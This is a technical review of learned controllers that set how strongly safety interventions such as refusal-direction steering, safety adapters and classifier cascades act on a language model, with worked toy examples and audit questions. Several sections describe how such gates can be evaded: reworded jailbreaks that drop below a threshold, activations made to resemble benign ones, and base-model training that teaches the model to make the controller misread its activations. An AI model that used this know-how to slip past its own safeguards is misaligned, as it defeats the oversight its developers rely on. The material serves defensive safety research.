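# Risks of letting a learned controller set the strength of AI safety interventions

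## What a strength controller is and which questions it raises

A strength controller is a trained component that sets how strongly a safety intervention acts on a language model for each request the model receives. Suppose someone asks a chat assistant which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. The base model, an ordinary large language model, processes the text and begins to compute an answer. The controller, usually far smaller, takes as input either the same text or the numbers the base model has computed so far, and outputs a strength. A strength near zero has little effect on the base model's answer, while a high strength pushes the model towards refusing. Most people who ask this question want to avoid the gas, but a few may want to make it, and how the system responds to that uncertainty depends largely on the strength the controller sets.

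A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a long vector of numbers, and these vectors are the model's activations. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the base model's activations while the model runs, which changes its behaviour without changing its weights.

The most important such vector for safety work is the refusal direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one in each of 13 open chat models. They averaged a model's activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They did this at many layers and token positions and kept the vector that worked best. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, including one for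 three health benefits of yoga, and erasing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, later computed eleven directions for different kinds of refusal. The directions were geometrically distinct, but steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. They differed mainly in how the refusals were worded. So a single number still describes the setting fairly well, at least for the refusal rate.

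To choose that number, a controller needs an estimate of risk. One common source is a probe, a small classifier trained on the base model's activations. In its simplest form, it multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds a constant, and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Probes add little computation because the base model computes the activations anyway, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The other common source is a guard model, a separate model that takes the text itself as input and labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. *TRACE* (2026) describes several, at least one of which also returns a numerical score. Guard models add more computation than probes. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) calculated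 that a guard as large as the base model adds 100% to the computation, against less than 1% for their classifiers that reuse the base model's activations. A probe or guard model becomes part of a strength controller when its score sets the strength of an intervention.

### One equation for several interventions

In its general form, steering with a controller is

h′ = h + a(x)·v

where h is an activation, v the steering vector, x the input, and a(x) the strength chosen for that input. Older steering methods use the same equation with a constant in place of a(x). A gate is the case in which a(x) takes only two values, zero and some fixed strength, and some designs let the strength vary by layer or by token as well. The size of a(x) means little by itself. Joad and colleagues steered one model at a strength of 100, another at 15 and a third at 2.5, all to drive refusals up, so strengths are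 comparable only within one model and one vector.

Safety adapters fit the same form. An adapter here is a small add-on network that takes in the base model's activations and makes its own, safer prediction of the next token. Krishna and colleagues mix the raw scores (logits) that the two networks give each possible next token, with weight λ on the base model and 1 − λ on the adapter, and let a safety classifier set λ. Write a(x) for 1 − λ, rearrange, and the mixture becomes

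z′ = z_base + a(x)·(z_adapter − z_base)

The bracketed term now takes the place of v. Unlike a steering vector, it changes with the input, but the controller's role is the same. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of interpolation to the activations themselves, between their original value and the value a steering method would give them. Its gate therefore works with many steering methods, and it learns when to steer separately from how to steer.

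The equation fits escalation to a stricter check a little more loosely, because escalation adds nothing to an activation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade built at Anthropic in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. Let a(x) be 1 when the first classifier escalates and 0 when it does not, and let s(x) be 1 when the stricter check would block and 0 when it would not. The system then blocks an exchange exactly when a(x)·s(x) = 1.

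These systems belong together because each multiplies its intervention by the strength a(x). Even a good steering vector, adapter or second classifier therefore contributes nothing on an input where a(x) is zero.

### Why designers left fixed strength behind

A constant strength has no such weakness, so there must be a good reason to give it up. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that unsafe behaviour persists when the strength is too small and that the model's performance degrades when it is too large. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, differ in how much steering they need before the model refuses. A single constant is too weak for some jailbreaks, yet it also makes the model refuse more benign requests.

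Joad and colleagues provide the clearest measurement. They used 200 test prompts, split equally between harmful prompts that the unsteered model refused, harmful ones it answered, benign ones it refused and benign ones it answered, so the unsteered model was right exactly half the time. With a fixed strength along any of the eleven directions, Google's Gemma model refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts but also at least 93% of the benign ones, and its accuracy stayed between 49% and 51.5%. Steering made the model refuse more often without making it better at telling harmful prompts from benign ones. In everyday use, steering would probably lead the model to refuse a smaller share of benign prompts, because the strengths tested were close to saturation and the test set was harsher than ordinary traffic, with half its benign prompts refused even without steering.

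Some results favour a constant strength. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) derives a direction by comparing a model trained to resist jailbreaks with the same model before that training. Adding this direction caused almost no false refusals up to a strength of 5, and about 21% at the strongest setting. In a demonstration in *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025), which used models that read both images and text, refusals began at a strength of around 0.4 for an unsafe query and around 0.6 for a safe one. A constant 0.5 would therefore have refused the unsafe query and allowed the safe one. But this is only one pair, and no constant works for every prompt if the thresholds overlap, for example if some harmful prompts need a strength of 0.7 and some harmless ones are refused at 0.5.

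Krishna and colleagues tested the same adapter at constant strengths and with a classifier that switched it fully on only for prompts it judged unsafe. At the best constant strength, the adapter cut the base model's score on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful prompts, by 45% and kept 91% of its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation. With the classifier, the StrongREJECT score fell by 93% and the model kept 98% of its MT-Bench score. This large gain from one small classifier helps explain why *ALTSTEER* (2026) can list four selective steering methods (CAST, AdaSteer, SafeSwitch and AlphaSteer).

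A controller does not fully remove the dilemma. In *Guiding Giants* (Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar, 2025), the controller's output is multiplied by a constant that the designer picks. Raising this constant from 2 to 4 increased refusals on a set of toxic prompts only from 93.0% to 95.1%, while the model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell from 49.8% to 42.1%.

### Failing open and failing closed

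A controller fails open when it errs by applying too little protection and fails closed when it errs by applying too much. The terms come from security engineering. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines failing open as falling back after an error to a state less secure than other available options, and warns that this gives administrators a false sense of security. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the opposite, *fail secure*, as a way of stopping that "prevents loss of secure state when a failure occurs". *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same terms to refusal training, which often fails open because suppressing part of one dominant safety feature can disable the whole protection.

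*PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that stops coding assistants from leaking confidential data, fails closed. It blocks the prompt if its classifier takes longer than ten seconds, returns unreadable output or cannot be reached. It does so because a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. This rule covers only errors the software can detect, so it does not apply when the classifier promptly returns a confident, well-formed but wrong verdict of "safe".

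Other designs deliberately weaken or switch off the intervention on unfamiliar prompts. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, measure how well the examples behind their steering support each new prompt. They reduce the strength when a prompt's unfamiliarity passes a chosen percentile, and switch steering off when the prompt has less support than every reference prompt. This is sensible for their main test, where a vector meant to make answers more truthful should not interfere with solving a maths problem. But if the same gate controlled a refusal vector, a harmful request in a sufficiently unfamiliar form would get no protection from it.

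### Three questions to test

*Can a person or a program lower a(x) on harmful inputs?* A tester can check this by having either one reword a harmful request, keeping the versions that still ask for the same harm, and comparing a(x) on each with the lowest strength at which the base model responds safely. The controller fails where a(x) drops below that strength. A low a(x) is not in itself a failure, since the base model refuses many harmful requests without the intervention.

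*Does a(x) go wrong on unfamiliar inputs without any alarm?* The tester leaves a language, a type of harm or a range of prompt lengths out of the controller's training data, then runs the controller on it. The tester records whether the strength was too high or too low and whether anything in the system signalled trouble. Without an alarm, a wrong strength looks like normal operation, so the operator doesn't know to fall back on something safer.

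*Does a good visible record hide a worsening base model?* This problem is called masking, and it can't be detected from the visible record alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a base model would misbehave on 4% of requests and the intervention corrects 90% of those cases. Users then see misbehaviour on 0.4% of requests. If a later version would misbehave on 8% of requests and the intervention corrects 95% of those cases, users still see 0.4%. Telling the two versions apart requires shadow runs, which repeat requests in a sandbox with the intervention off and never show the output to users.

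### Where the pressure comes from

A controller can fail by accident when it receives an unfamiliar input. It can also fail under optimisation pressure, which searches for the controller's errors or rewards them. This pressure has three sources.

Users can try one wording after another and get a hint about a(x) from each answer or refusal, even if they never see its value.

The training of the base model is a less visible source. When developers train it with the controller running, they reward the output after the intervention. An update can raise that reward by making the base model behave better, or by changing the activations so that the controller misreads them. If the intervention already corrects a fault, the reward does little to train that fault out of the base model. All of this can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

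The third source is the controller's own training objective. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that when they trained the gate and intervention together only to move unwanted activations towards wanted ones, the strengths went close to 1 for every input. They had to add a term that rewarded leaving harmless text alone. If a team instead penalises over-refusal on traffic that is almost all harmless, the strengths could drift too low, because lowering a(x) everywhere is an easy way to satisfy the objective.

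Direct evidence on these questions is scarce. Hegazy and colleagues describe the attack, in which a harmful prompt produces activations that resemble those of a benign prompt, so the controller sets the strength to about zero. They call for tests of it but don't report any. Zhao and colleagues tried their method against seven existing kinds of attack, which is a weaker test than an attacker who knows the defence and optimises against it. Both teams worked with models of roughly one to nine billion parameters. The evidence from large commercial models, by Cunningham and colleagues on Claude and Kramár and colleagues on Gemini, concerns classifiers and probes that flag, escalate or block, rather than controllers that set strength. Some of it should still apply to controllers. For example, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalise badly to long ones, and a controller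 built on such a probe would have the same problem. Masking is harder to study by analogy because it requires following one base model, with the intervention off, through successive rounds of training, which none of these experiments did.

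## How current designs compute the strength

The equation h′ = h + a(x)·v does not specify how to compute a(x). Published controllers range from a comparison with one threshold to a network with about 42 million weights, and they can assign quite different strengths to the same prompt. A toy example with invented numbers and controller settings shows how. Suppose the base model's activations held only two numbers instead of several thousand. The first measures how far the model leans towards refusing, and the second measures how strongly harmful content registers. A jailbreak produces the activation (−3, 4), a reworded version of it produces (−4, 3), and a harmless question produces (−2, 0). The first number is negative each time, so the unsteered model answers all three prompts. A good controller would push both jailbreaks towards refusal and leave the harmless question alone.

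### Switching the intervention on or off

Researchers still compare most new designs with Conditional Activation Steering (CAST). Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built it from two vectors. The behaviour vector v pushes the model towards refusal, and the condition vector c serves to detect the prompts that call for the push:

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h))·α·v

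Here proj_c h is the part of the activation that lies along c, and sim is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The gate f is 1 when the similarity exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, and α is the fixed strength. The similarity simplifies to |h·c| / (|h||c|), so an activation pointing directly away from c scores as high as one pointing along it. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply tanh to the projection to make behaviour more predictable.

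In the toy example, let c be (0, 1) and θ be 0.7. The jailbreak scores 4/5 = 0.8 and gets the full push. The reworded jailbreak makes the same request but scores 3/5 = 0.6 and gets none. The harmless question scores 0. Lowering θ to 0.5 would catch both jailbreaks, but in a real model some harmless prompts would also cross the threshold.

Lee and colleagues computed both vectors from contrasting examples. For c, they generated 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories of harm and paired each prompt with a random instruction from Alpaca, a public set of mostly harmless requests. They averaged the activations over all tokens of each prompt and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the averages vary most. For v, they combined 100 Alpaca instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers. They then used a grid search to choose the layer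 to check, the threshold, and whether harmful prompts should score above or below it, since in some layers they score lower than harmless ones.

This search optimises only detection. The re-implementation in *C-ΔΘ* (2026) keeps the setting with the best F1 score, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught. *PatchBench* (2026) also fits the gate by F1 and takes α from an earlier search on steering without a gate. Neither procedure measures how much steering an individual prompt needs.

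Implementations also differ in when they check the condition. Lee and colleagues describe a condition that either the prompt or the generated text can trigger, after which steering stays on. The version in *C-ΔΘ*, which follows the official code, checks only while the model processes the prompt. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) re-evaluate the gate at every generated token. Results labelled "CAST" may therefore come from different controllers.

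That may be one reason why its reported performance varies widely. Hegazy and colleagues found that CAST raised refusals on Llama-3.1-8B from 32.0% to 46.0% on ToxicChat, a set of toxic prompts from real users, and lowered accuracy on grade-school maths only from 77.6% to 75.4%. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) reported scores of 0% on two maths tests for all three models they steered with CAST, including a Llama-3.1-8B that scored 81% on one of the tests without steering. They attribute this to the gate misclassifying maths problems as malicious prompts. *ALTSTEER* supports this explanation. Its grid search picked layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25, and many harmless maths questions then fell on the harmful side of that threshold. Hegazy and colleagues had searched for a threshold between 0 and 0.06. The choice of threshold probably accounts for much of the gap.

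SafeSwitch replaces the single similarity with two probes. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, reason that a harmful answer requires both a harmful instruction and a model that complies with it. One probe estimates the probability of each, and the controller multiplies them:

p_unsafe = p_harmful instruction × p_compliance

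If the product exceeds 0.5, the controller switches on a refusal head, a set of trained weights T_R that it adds to the model's output layer T. The output layer turns the final activation H into a score for every possible next token, so the intervention amounts to

z′ = (T + a(x)·T_R)·H

with a(x) equal to 0 or 1. The product makes the switch fairly conservative. If the probes return 0.9 and 0.5, the result is 0.45 and the head stays off, even though the controller is nearly certain that the request is harmful. An attacker can thus defeat the gate by making the request look innocent or by making compliance look unlikely. The benefit is that the head also stays off when the base model is about to refuse by itself.

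Generated tokens make the compliance probe more accurate but the instruction probe less accurate, since the instruction probe's correct output depends only on the prompt. Han and colleagues therefore apply the instruction probe before generation and the compliance probe after three generated tokens. With this timing, the two probes together reached an F1 score above 90% on Llama-3.1-8B.

To train the refusal head, Han and colleagues had GPT-4 write explained refusals to harmful requests. The original Llama complied with 58.1% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a test covering those same 45 categories of harm. With the head always on, it complied with only 2.3%, but its score on harmless prompts that sound harmful dropped from 73.5 to 36.5. With the gate, it complied with 6.6% of the harmful requests and scored 62.5 on the harmless ones, so the gate prevented about 70% of the drop with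 only a small increase in harmful compliance. The 6.6% makes the method look more effective than it would be on unfamiliar requests, because the head had trained on SORRY-Bench instructions. When they trained it only on requests from another benchmark, compliance on SORRY-Bench was 29.6%, still about half the original rate.

*ALTSTEER* uses a different signal, the cosine similarity between the activation at the final prompt token and a refusal vector, averaged over all layers. Its gate opens when this average is positive. The strength then follows a fixed schedule. At token i of an answer with maximum length T, the push towards refusal is proportional to 1 − √(i/T), and a push towards constructive alternatives is proportional to 1 + √(i/T). By token T/4, the push towards refusal has fallen by half and the push towards alternatives has grown by half, so the answer can open with a refusal and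 go on to something useful.

This gate tests whether the model already leans towards refusing. In the toy example, it would stay shut for all three prompts because their first numbers are all negative. The gate separated maths questions from harmful requests more cleanly than CAST did, but a jailbreak that works by moving the activation away from refusal would also shut the gate, switching off the steering that should counter the jailbreak.

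### Fitting a line to the strength each prompt needed

AdaSteer, by Zhao and colleagues, does nearly the reverse. They computed a refusal direction from the same contrast that *ALTSTEER* uses, between harmful prompts the model refused and harmful prompts it answered. Then they steered each answered prompt at increasing strengths until the model refused. The further a prompt's activation lay against the refusal direction, the more steering it needed, and the relation was close to linear. So they set the strength by

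λ_r = w_r·pos_RD + b_r

where pos_RD is the activation's position along the refusal direction, measured from the average answered harmful prompt. They call the fit a logistic regression, but the formula is a straight line. Its slope w_r is negative, so the strength rises as the position falls.

If each toy prompt's first number is its position, the slope is −0.2 and the constant is 0.1, the jailbreak gets a strength of 0.7. The reworded jailbreak, which escaped the step gate, now gets the strongest push, at 0.9. Unfortunately, the harmless question gets 0.5.

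The same thing happens in real models. On Llama-3.1, ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, had an average position of −51.0. Prompts from GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of tokens to a request, averaged −26.4. The line gave the ordinary instructions a refusal strength of 0.09 and the attacks 0.08, so along this direction alone, the controller would steer harmless prompts slightly more strongly than attacks.

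Zhao and colleagues therefore added a harmfulness direction, which runs from harmful prompts the model answers to harmless prompts it answers. A line of the same form sets a compliance strength:

λ_c = w_c·pos_HD + b_c

To fit it, they took harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused and recorded how much steering made the model accept each one. Ordinary instructions and GCG prompts separate well on this direction, with average compliance strengths of 0.22 for the instructions and 0.01 for the GCG prompts. In the toy example, let the compliance strength be 0.5 minus 0.125 times the second number. This gives 0 for the jailbreak, 0.125 for the reworded one and 0.5 for the harmless question. Subtracting these from the refusal strengths leaves 0.7, 0.775 and 0, which is what a good controller should produce.

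The subtraction is legitimate because, as Zhao and colleagues write the formula, both terms push along the same line. They get their compliance vector by projecting the harmfulness direction onto the refusal direction, so the result is a multiple of the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction adds information about when to push. Without the compliance term, Llama-3.1 resisted jailbreaks almost as well (91.6% instead of 91.9%), but it answered only 74.4% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, down from 97.8%.

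Zhao and colleagues based these lines on only 15 answered harmful prompts for Llama-3.1, 13 for Qwen2.5 and 5 for Gemma-2. They then adjusted the lines by grid search on a validation set that included four popular jailbreak templates, and this tuning may account for much of the method's performance. On Qwen2.5, the harmfulness direction barely separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts, and they credit the tuning for the good results there. They also set upper and lower limits on λ_r and λ_c, since extreme strengths stop helping and can garble the output.

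Even so, AdaSteer's training target has an advantage over a harmful-or-harmless label, because it records how much steering changed the model's behaviour. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* computes the strength directly, without such measurements. It averages the activations of accepted prompts and refused prompts separately, then makes the steering step as long as the distance from the current activation to the nearer average. An activation far from both averages gets a long step, so an unfamiliar prompt tends to receive more steering, whereas the gate of Dalili and colleagues would give it less.

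### Training a network to output the strength

Weighted Activation Steering (WAS), by Hegazy and colleagues, comes closest to the plain idea of a learned controller. It works in four steps.

1. The base model processes the prompt. The controller takes the activations of the last third of the layers at the final prompt token and joins them into one long vector. For Llama-3.1-8B that means ten layers of 4,096 numbers each, or 40,960 inputs.
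2. These inputs pass through a hidden layer of 1,024 units, which alone has about 42 million weights. That is large for a probe but only about half a percent of the base model.
3. The network outputs a scalar s and one number per layer of the base model. A sigmoid function squeezes each of the latter into a weight w_l between 0 and 1.
4. While the model generates its answer, the system adds s·w_l·α_global·d to the activations of each layer l. Here d is a fixed refusal direction, and α_global is a constant that Hegazy and colleagues set to 2.

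Hegazy and colleagues computed the direction d by averaging the output-layer vectors of refusal phrases such as "I cannot", subtracting the average for phrases such as "Sure", and scaling the result to length one. The more common method is to compare activations on two sets of prompts.

The controller was trained on stored activations from a frozen base model. The harmful prompts came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and the benign ones from Alpaca. The loss is the average squared distance of s from 1 on harmful prompts and from 0 on benign ones, so it does not directly reward good layer weights.

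A tiny version of the network can process the toy prompts. Let its two hidden units compute

r₁ = max(0, second number − 1)
r₂ = max(0, −first number − 3)

and let s = 0.3·r₁ + 0.1·r₂. For the jailbreak, r₁ is 3 and r₂ is 0, so s is 0.9. For the reworded jailbreak they are 2 and 1, so s is 0.7. For the harmless question both are 0, and so is s. Now suppose that the base model has two layers, with weights sigmoid(r₁ − 3) and sigmoid(r₂). Both weights are 0.5 for the jailbreak, and with α_global = 2 each layer gets a push of 0.9. For the reworded version the weights are 0.27 and 0.73, so the early layer gets 0.38 and the late layer 1.02. The network can bend its response wherever the training data call for it, whereas a line cannot. But with 42 million weights, nobody can predict its output on a new kind of prompt by inspecting the formula.

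On Llama-3.1-8B, WAS raised refusals from 32.0% to 93.0% on ToxicChat and from 12.2% to 78.9% on a collection of jailbreak prompts found in the wild. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell from 63.0% to 60.8%, about twice the loss that CAST caused. Maths scores barely changed, and on general instructions the steered model tied with the original. The losses varied more on Mistral-7B, where accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 69.8% to 65.4%. On the small Llama-3.2-1B, however, the model refused 87.2% of the jailbreak prompts under a method with constant strength, compared with 78.0% under WAS.

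The refusal figures deserve some caution because Hegazy and colleagues mainly counted refusals by searching for the same phrases they had used to build d, including common ones such as "I don't" and "designed to". Steering along d makes those phrases more likely, so an answer could open with an apology, continue with the harmful content and still count as a refusal. They used GPT-4o as a second judge for less obvious cases. It is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from wording alone.

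An ablation by Hegazy and colleagues suggests that the distribution of steering across layers matters a great deal. Fixing every layer weight at 0.5 and letting the network control only s reduced refusals on ToxicChat from 93.0% to 71.8%, even though the learned weights averaged 0.509 and the total steering was therefore about the same. Steering only the last ten layers gave 81.2%, and only the first eleven gave 52.4%.

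WAS computes its strength once, at the end of the prompt, and patches the decoding steps that follow. A builder should check whether the patch reaches the first token of the answer, because the model normally predicts that token from the prompt pass. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* steers only that first token during decoding, on the grounds that it largely determines what comes next.

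### Learning a map that spares harmless activations

AlphaSteer dispenses with a separate risk score. Sheng and colleagues replace the strength and the fixed vector with a matrix Δ that turns each activation into its own steering vector:

h′ = h + λ·(Δh)

The constant λ scales the whole effect. Δh is meant to be close to zero when h comes from a harmless prompt, and close to a refusal vector r when it comes from a malicious one. The length of Δh therefore serves as a(x), without a threshold.

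To meet the requirement for harmless prompts, the method uses the null space of the harmless activations, which is the set of directions in which those activations have no component. It takes many harmless activations, finds the directions in which they are smallest, and builds a projection that keeps only those directions. When a prompt resembles the harmless sample, the projection removes almost all of its activation, so the rest of Δ has almost nothing to act on. Regularised least squares then fits the rest of Δ to map the projected malicious activations to r. The solution has a closed form, so no gradient descent is needed.

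In the toy example, the harmless activation (−2, 0) lies along the first axis, so the projection removes the first number of each activation and keeps the second. This leaves 4 for the jailbreak, 3 for the reworded jailbreak and 0 for the harmless question. Without regularisation, the multiplier that brings 4 and 3 closest to 1 is (4 + 3)/(16 + 9) = 0.28. The strengths are therefore 1.12, 0.84 and exactly 0, respectively.

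That zero depends on the sample. A harmless question at (−2, 2), perhaps from a historian asking about poison gas, would get 0.56, because no harmless example in the sample extended in that direction. The map is also linear, so the strength can be negative. An activation at (−2, −1) would get −0.28, a push away from refusal. Nothing in the formula prevents this, so a builder might want to check for it. In real models the protection is approximate even within the sample, since harmless activations extend at least a little in nearly every direction. Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest components, up to a chosen percentage, as zero.

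The results are strong for such a simple fit. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average rate of successful defence against seven kinds of jailbreak rose from 20.6% to 97.3%, while the average score on four tests of ordinary usefulness fell from 77.6% to 75.9%. Adding r at constant strength stopped every attack but cut the usefulness score to 19.7%, so the map avoided nearly all of that loss. The map did less well on Llama-3.1-8B against Cipher, an attack that encodes the request, where it stopped 63% of attempts. Constant strength stopped all of them, so the map probably set the strength too low.

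### Setting the strength per token or per neuron

A harmless prompt can lead to a harmful answer, and most words in a harmful answer are innocuous. Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, therefore computes a strength for every token at every layer it steers:

g_l(t) = sigmoid(θ_l·t + b_l)

where t is the token's activation at layer l, and θ_l and b_l are learned. This value sets how far the activation moves towards its steered version, and the designer can still scale the intervention by a global constant λ.

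The gate at each layer is a logistic regression that the team trained on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. They first reduced each activation to five principal components, because a classifier with thousands of inputs and only 64 examples can separate the two sets by chance. Single tokens had no toxicity labels, so they also averaged the activations over each sentence, although the gate later acts on single tokens.

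Another mismatch arises during use. The gate was trained on activations from an unsteered model, but at a late layer it receives activations that steering at earlier layers has already changed. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that this is harmless because an activation that already looks less toxic gets less additional steering. A version trained with the steering active performed about as well, which supports their argument.

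The DSAS paper compares methods at the strength that reduced toxicity most within two limits. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5%, and MMLU accuracy could fall by at most 3%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the unsteered model gave toxic completions to 29.4% of the test prompts. A simple steering vector at constant strength reduced this to 14.2%, and the same vector with DSAS reduced it to 9.8%. If a layer's classifier learns nothing useful, its output stays near 0.5, and every token gets about half the intervention. This failure is mild, but it protects harmful cases too little and disturbs harmless ones needlessly.

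GAPS divides the strength more finely still. A neuron here means a single number in the activation, and Fereidouni and colleagues ask which neurons need a push at all. Their update is

h′ = h + α·g(h)·(m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

The factor g(h) is an existing gate from CAST or DSAS, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The masks m_sep and m_post contain a 0 or 1 for each neuron. Setting every entry in both masks to 1 recovers CAST or DSAS.

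The mask m_sep stays fixed during use and keeps only neurons whose values differ reliably between examples of wanted and unwanted text. A neuron's score is the probability that a random unwanted example produces a higher value than a random wanted one, so an uninformative neuron scores 0.5. With 700 examples of each kind, the cutoff that Fereidouni and colleagues chose keeps neurons that score below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

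The mask m_post changes with every generated token. It models each neuron's values with two bell curves, one for wanted and one for unwanted text, and allows steering only if the neuron's current value fits the unwanted curve better. Suppose a neuron averages 0 on wanted text and 2 on unwanted text, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The mask then allows steering whenever the value exceeds 1, which also happens for about 16% of values from wanted text. If only 1% of tokens are unwanted, roughly 95% of the values above 1 come from wanted text. The gate g(h) screens out many of these cases, which arise because the mask's comparison gives both kinds of text equal prior probability. Fereidouni and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a lower prior for unwanted text when traffic is mostly benign.

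The tests compared methods under a similar limit on lost capability. On Gemma-3 4B, DSAS alone reduced toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding both masks reduced them to 0.48%. On Qwen-3 1.7B, DSAS alone reduced them from 6.42% to 4.06% and adding both masks reduced them to 2.32%, but using m_post without m_sep reduced them further, to 1.86%. These tests measured toxicity and the removal of concepts such as "football" on small models, so they provide little evidence about refusing dangerous requests.

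### What is learned and what stays fixed

In all seven designs, people still choose at least one number that affects the strength. The designs differ in how late they can still change it. If a conversation turns harmful in the middle of an answer, a controller that sets the strength at the end of the prompt cannot adjust it until the next turn.

| Design | Learned or estimated from data | Fixed by the designer | When the strength is updated |
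|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Condition and refusal vectors, layer to check, threshold | Strength α, layers to steer | Once per prompt in the official code, every token in some re-implementations |
| SafeSwitch | Two probes, refusal head | Threshold of 0.5 | Once, after three tokens of the answer |
| AdaSteer | Two directions, slope and constant of two lines | Upper and lower limits on both strengths | Once per prompt |
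| WAS | Network that outputs s and the layer weights | Phrases that define the refusal direction, constant α_global | Once per prompt |
| AlphaSteer | Refusal vector, matrix Δ | Constant λ, share of components treated as zero | With each activation it steers |
| DSAS | One logistic regression per layer | Underlying steering method, constant λ | Every token, separately at each layer |
| GAPS | Mask of informative neurons, two bell curves per neuron | Constant α, cutoff for the mask, equal prior probabilities | Every generated token, separately for each neuron |

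## Checking what the controller was trained to do

A robustness test measures whether a controller keeps meeting its training objective on new or hostile inputs. If the objective was wrong, the controller can pass and still protect poorly, so an audit should start with the loss function. A controller should give each harmful request at least the lowest intervention strength at which the base model responds safely, and give harmless requests little or none. Designers usually train it on a substitute for this goal: whether the prompt looks harmful, how much strength it takes to change the answer, or how good the resulting answer is.

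### Three substitutes for the aim

WAS and DSAS both train on whether the prompt looks harmful. In DSAS, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use a classifier's probability directly as the strength. They checked that this probability is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the cases scored 0.7 really are of the unwanted kind. But even a well-calibrated probability of harm doesn't measure how much steering the model needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives an ambiguous request for a poison recipe a probability of 0.6, and that the base model starts refusing at a strength of 0.7. The model then answers in full, even if 0.6 is the correct probability. A blatant request gets a strength near 1, which gains nothing if the model would have refused without steering.

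AdaSteer comes closer to the aim, since its designers measured the strength at which each harmful prompt flipped to a refusal. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a related rule for a small model's answers about being shut down. The rule applies a minimum step, up to a strength of 0.20, and limits how much probability the two answer options may lose together. It won a comparison of 160 configurations on the training data. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) gives the idea a formal statement for image generators:

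β_c = inf{β ≥ 0 : μ_c(β) ≥ τ}

Here μ_c(β) is the average reward of the images for prompt c at strength β, and τ is the target. The formula gives the smallest strength that reaches the target, which also keeps the output distribution as close as possible to the original model's.

Training a controller to apply the minimum strength that causes a refusal leaves no safety margin, so a slight rewording can make a prompt need more strength than the controller applies. Measurements of that minimum also hold for only one version of the base model. The right strength for harmless prompts is zero, not the minimum that causes a refusal, so a designer still needs a way to distinguish them from harmful ones.

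Training on the outcome avoids these problems by scoring the steered answer itself, but it then depends entirely on the scorer. In *Agent MechSuits* (2026), a language model acts as the controller for a command-line agent. It compares the unsteered output with outputs at several strengths, and alternates between adjusting the strength and submitting its own evaluation of safety and usefulness. Since the same model chooses the strength and grades the result, a kind of harm it fails to recognise will distort both the choice and the grade.

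### The layer weights in WAS

WAS makes a good worked audit because Hegazy and colleagues publish the whole objective. Written out, the loss on the scalar output s is

L = λ·mean over harmful prompts of (s − 1)² + (1 − λ)·mean over benign prompts of s²

with λ effectively 0.5. The loss contains neither the refusal vector nor the base model's answer. Training uses stored activations without any steering, so it can't register whether a given strength makes the model refuse. The best possible s under this loss is the probability that a prompt is harmful, given a training mix in which half the prompts are.

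The layer weights are missing from the loss too. Write r for the output of the hidden layer. The two parts of the controller's output are then

s = u·r + c
w = sigmoid(V·r + b)

where u, c, V and b are parameters. Since V and b affect only w, and w does not appear in L, both ∂L/∂V and ∂L/∂b are zero. Gradient descent therefore leaves V and b at their random starting values, apart from any weight decay, which would shrink them without teaching them anything. Starting values centred on zero make V·r + b roughly zero on average, and sigmoid(0) is 0.5, close to the reported mean weight of 0.509. All this follows from the published equations, and the code may differ from them.

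Hegazy and colleagues acknowledge that the loss supervises only s, but they argue that the layer weights learn indirectly, because gradients from s train the shared hidden layer to separate harmful from benign prompts and the weights depend on that layer. As evidence, they describe weights between 0.3 and 0.65 that vary with the type of harm. Layers 3 to 8 get more weight for dangerous content, layers 12 to 16 for privacy violations, and layers 24 to 27 for deception and hate speech.

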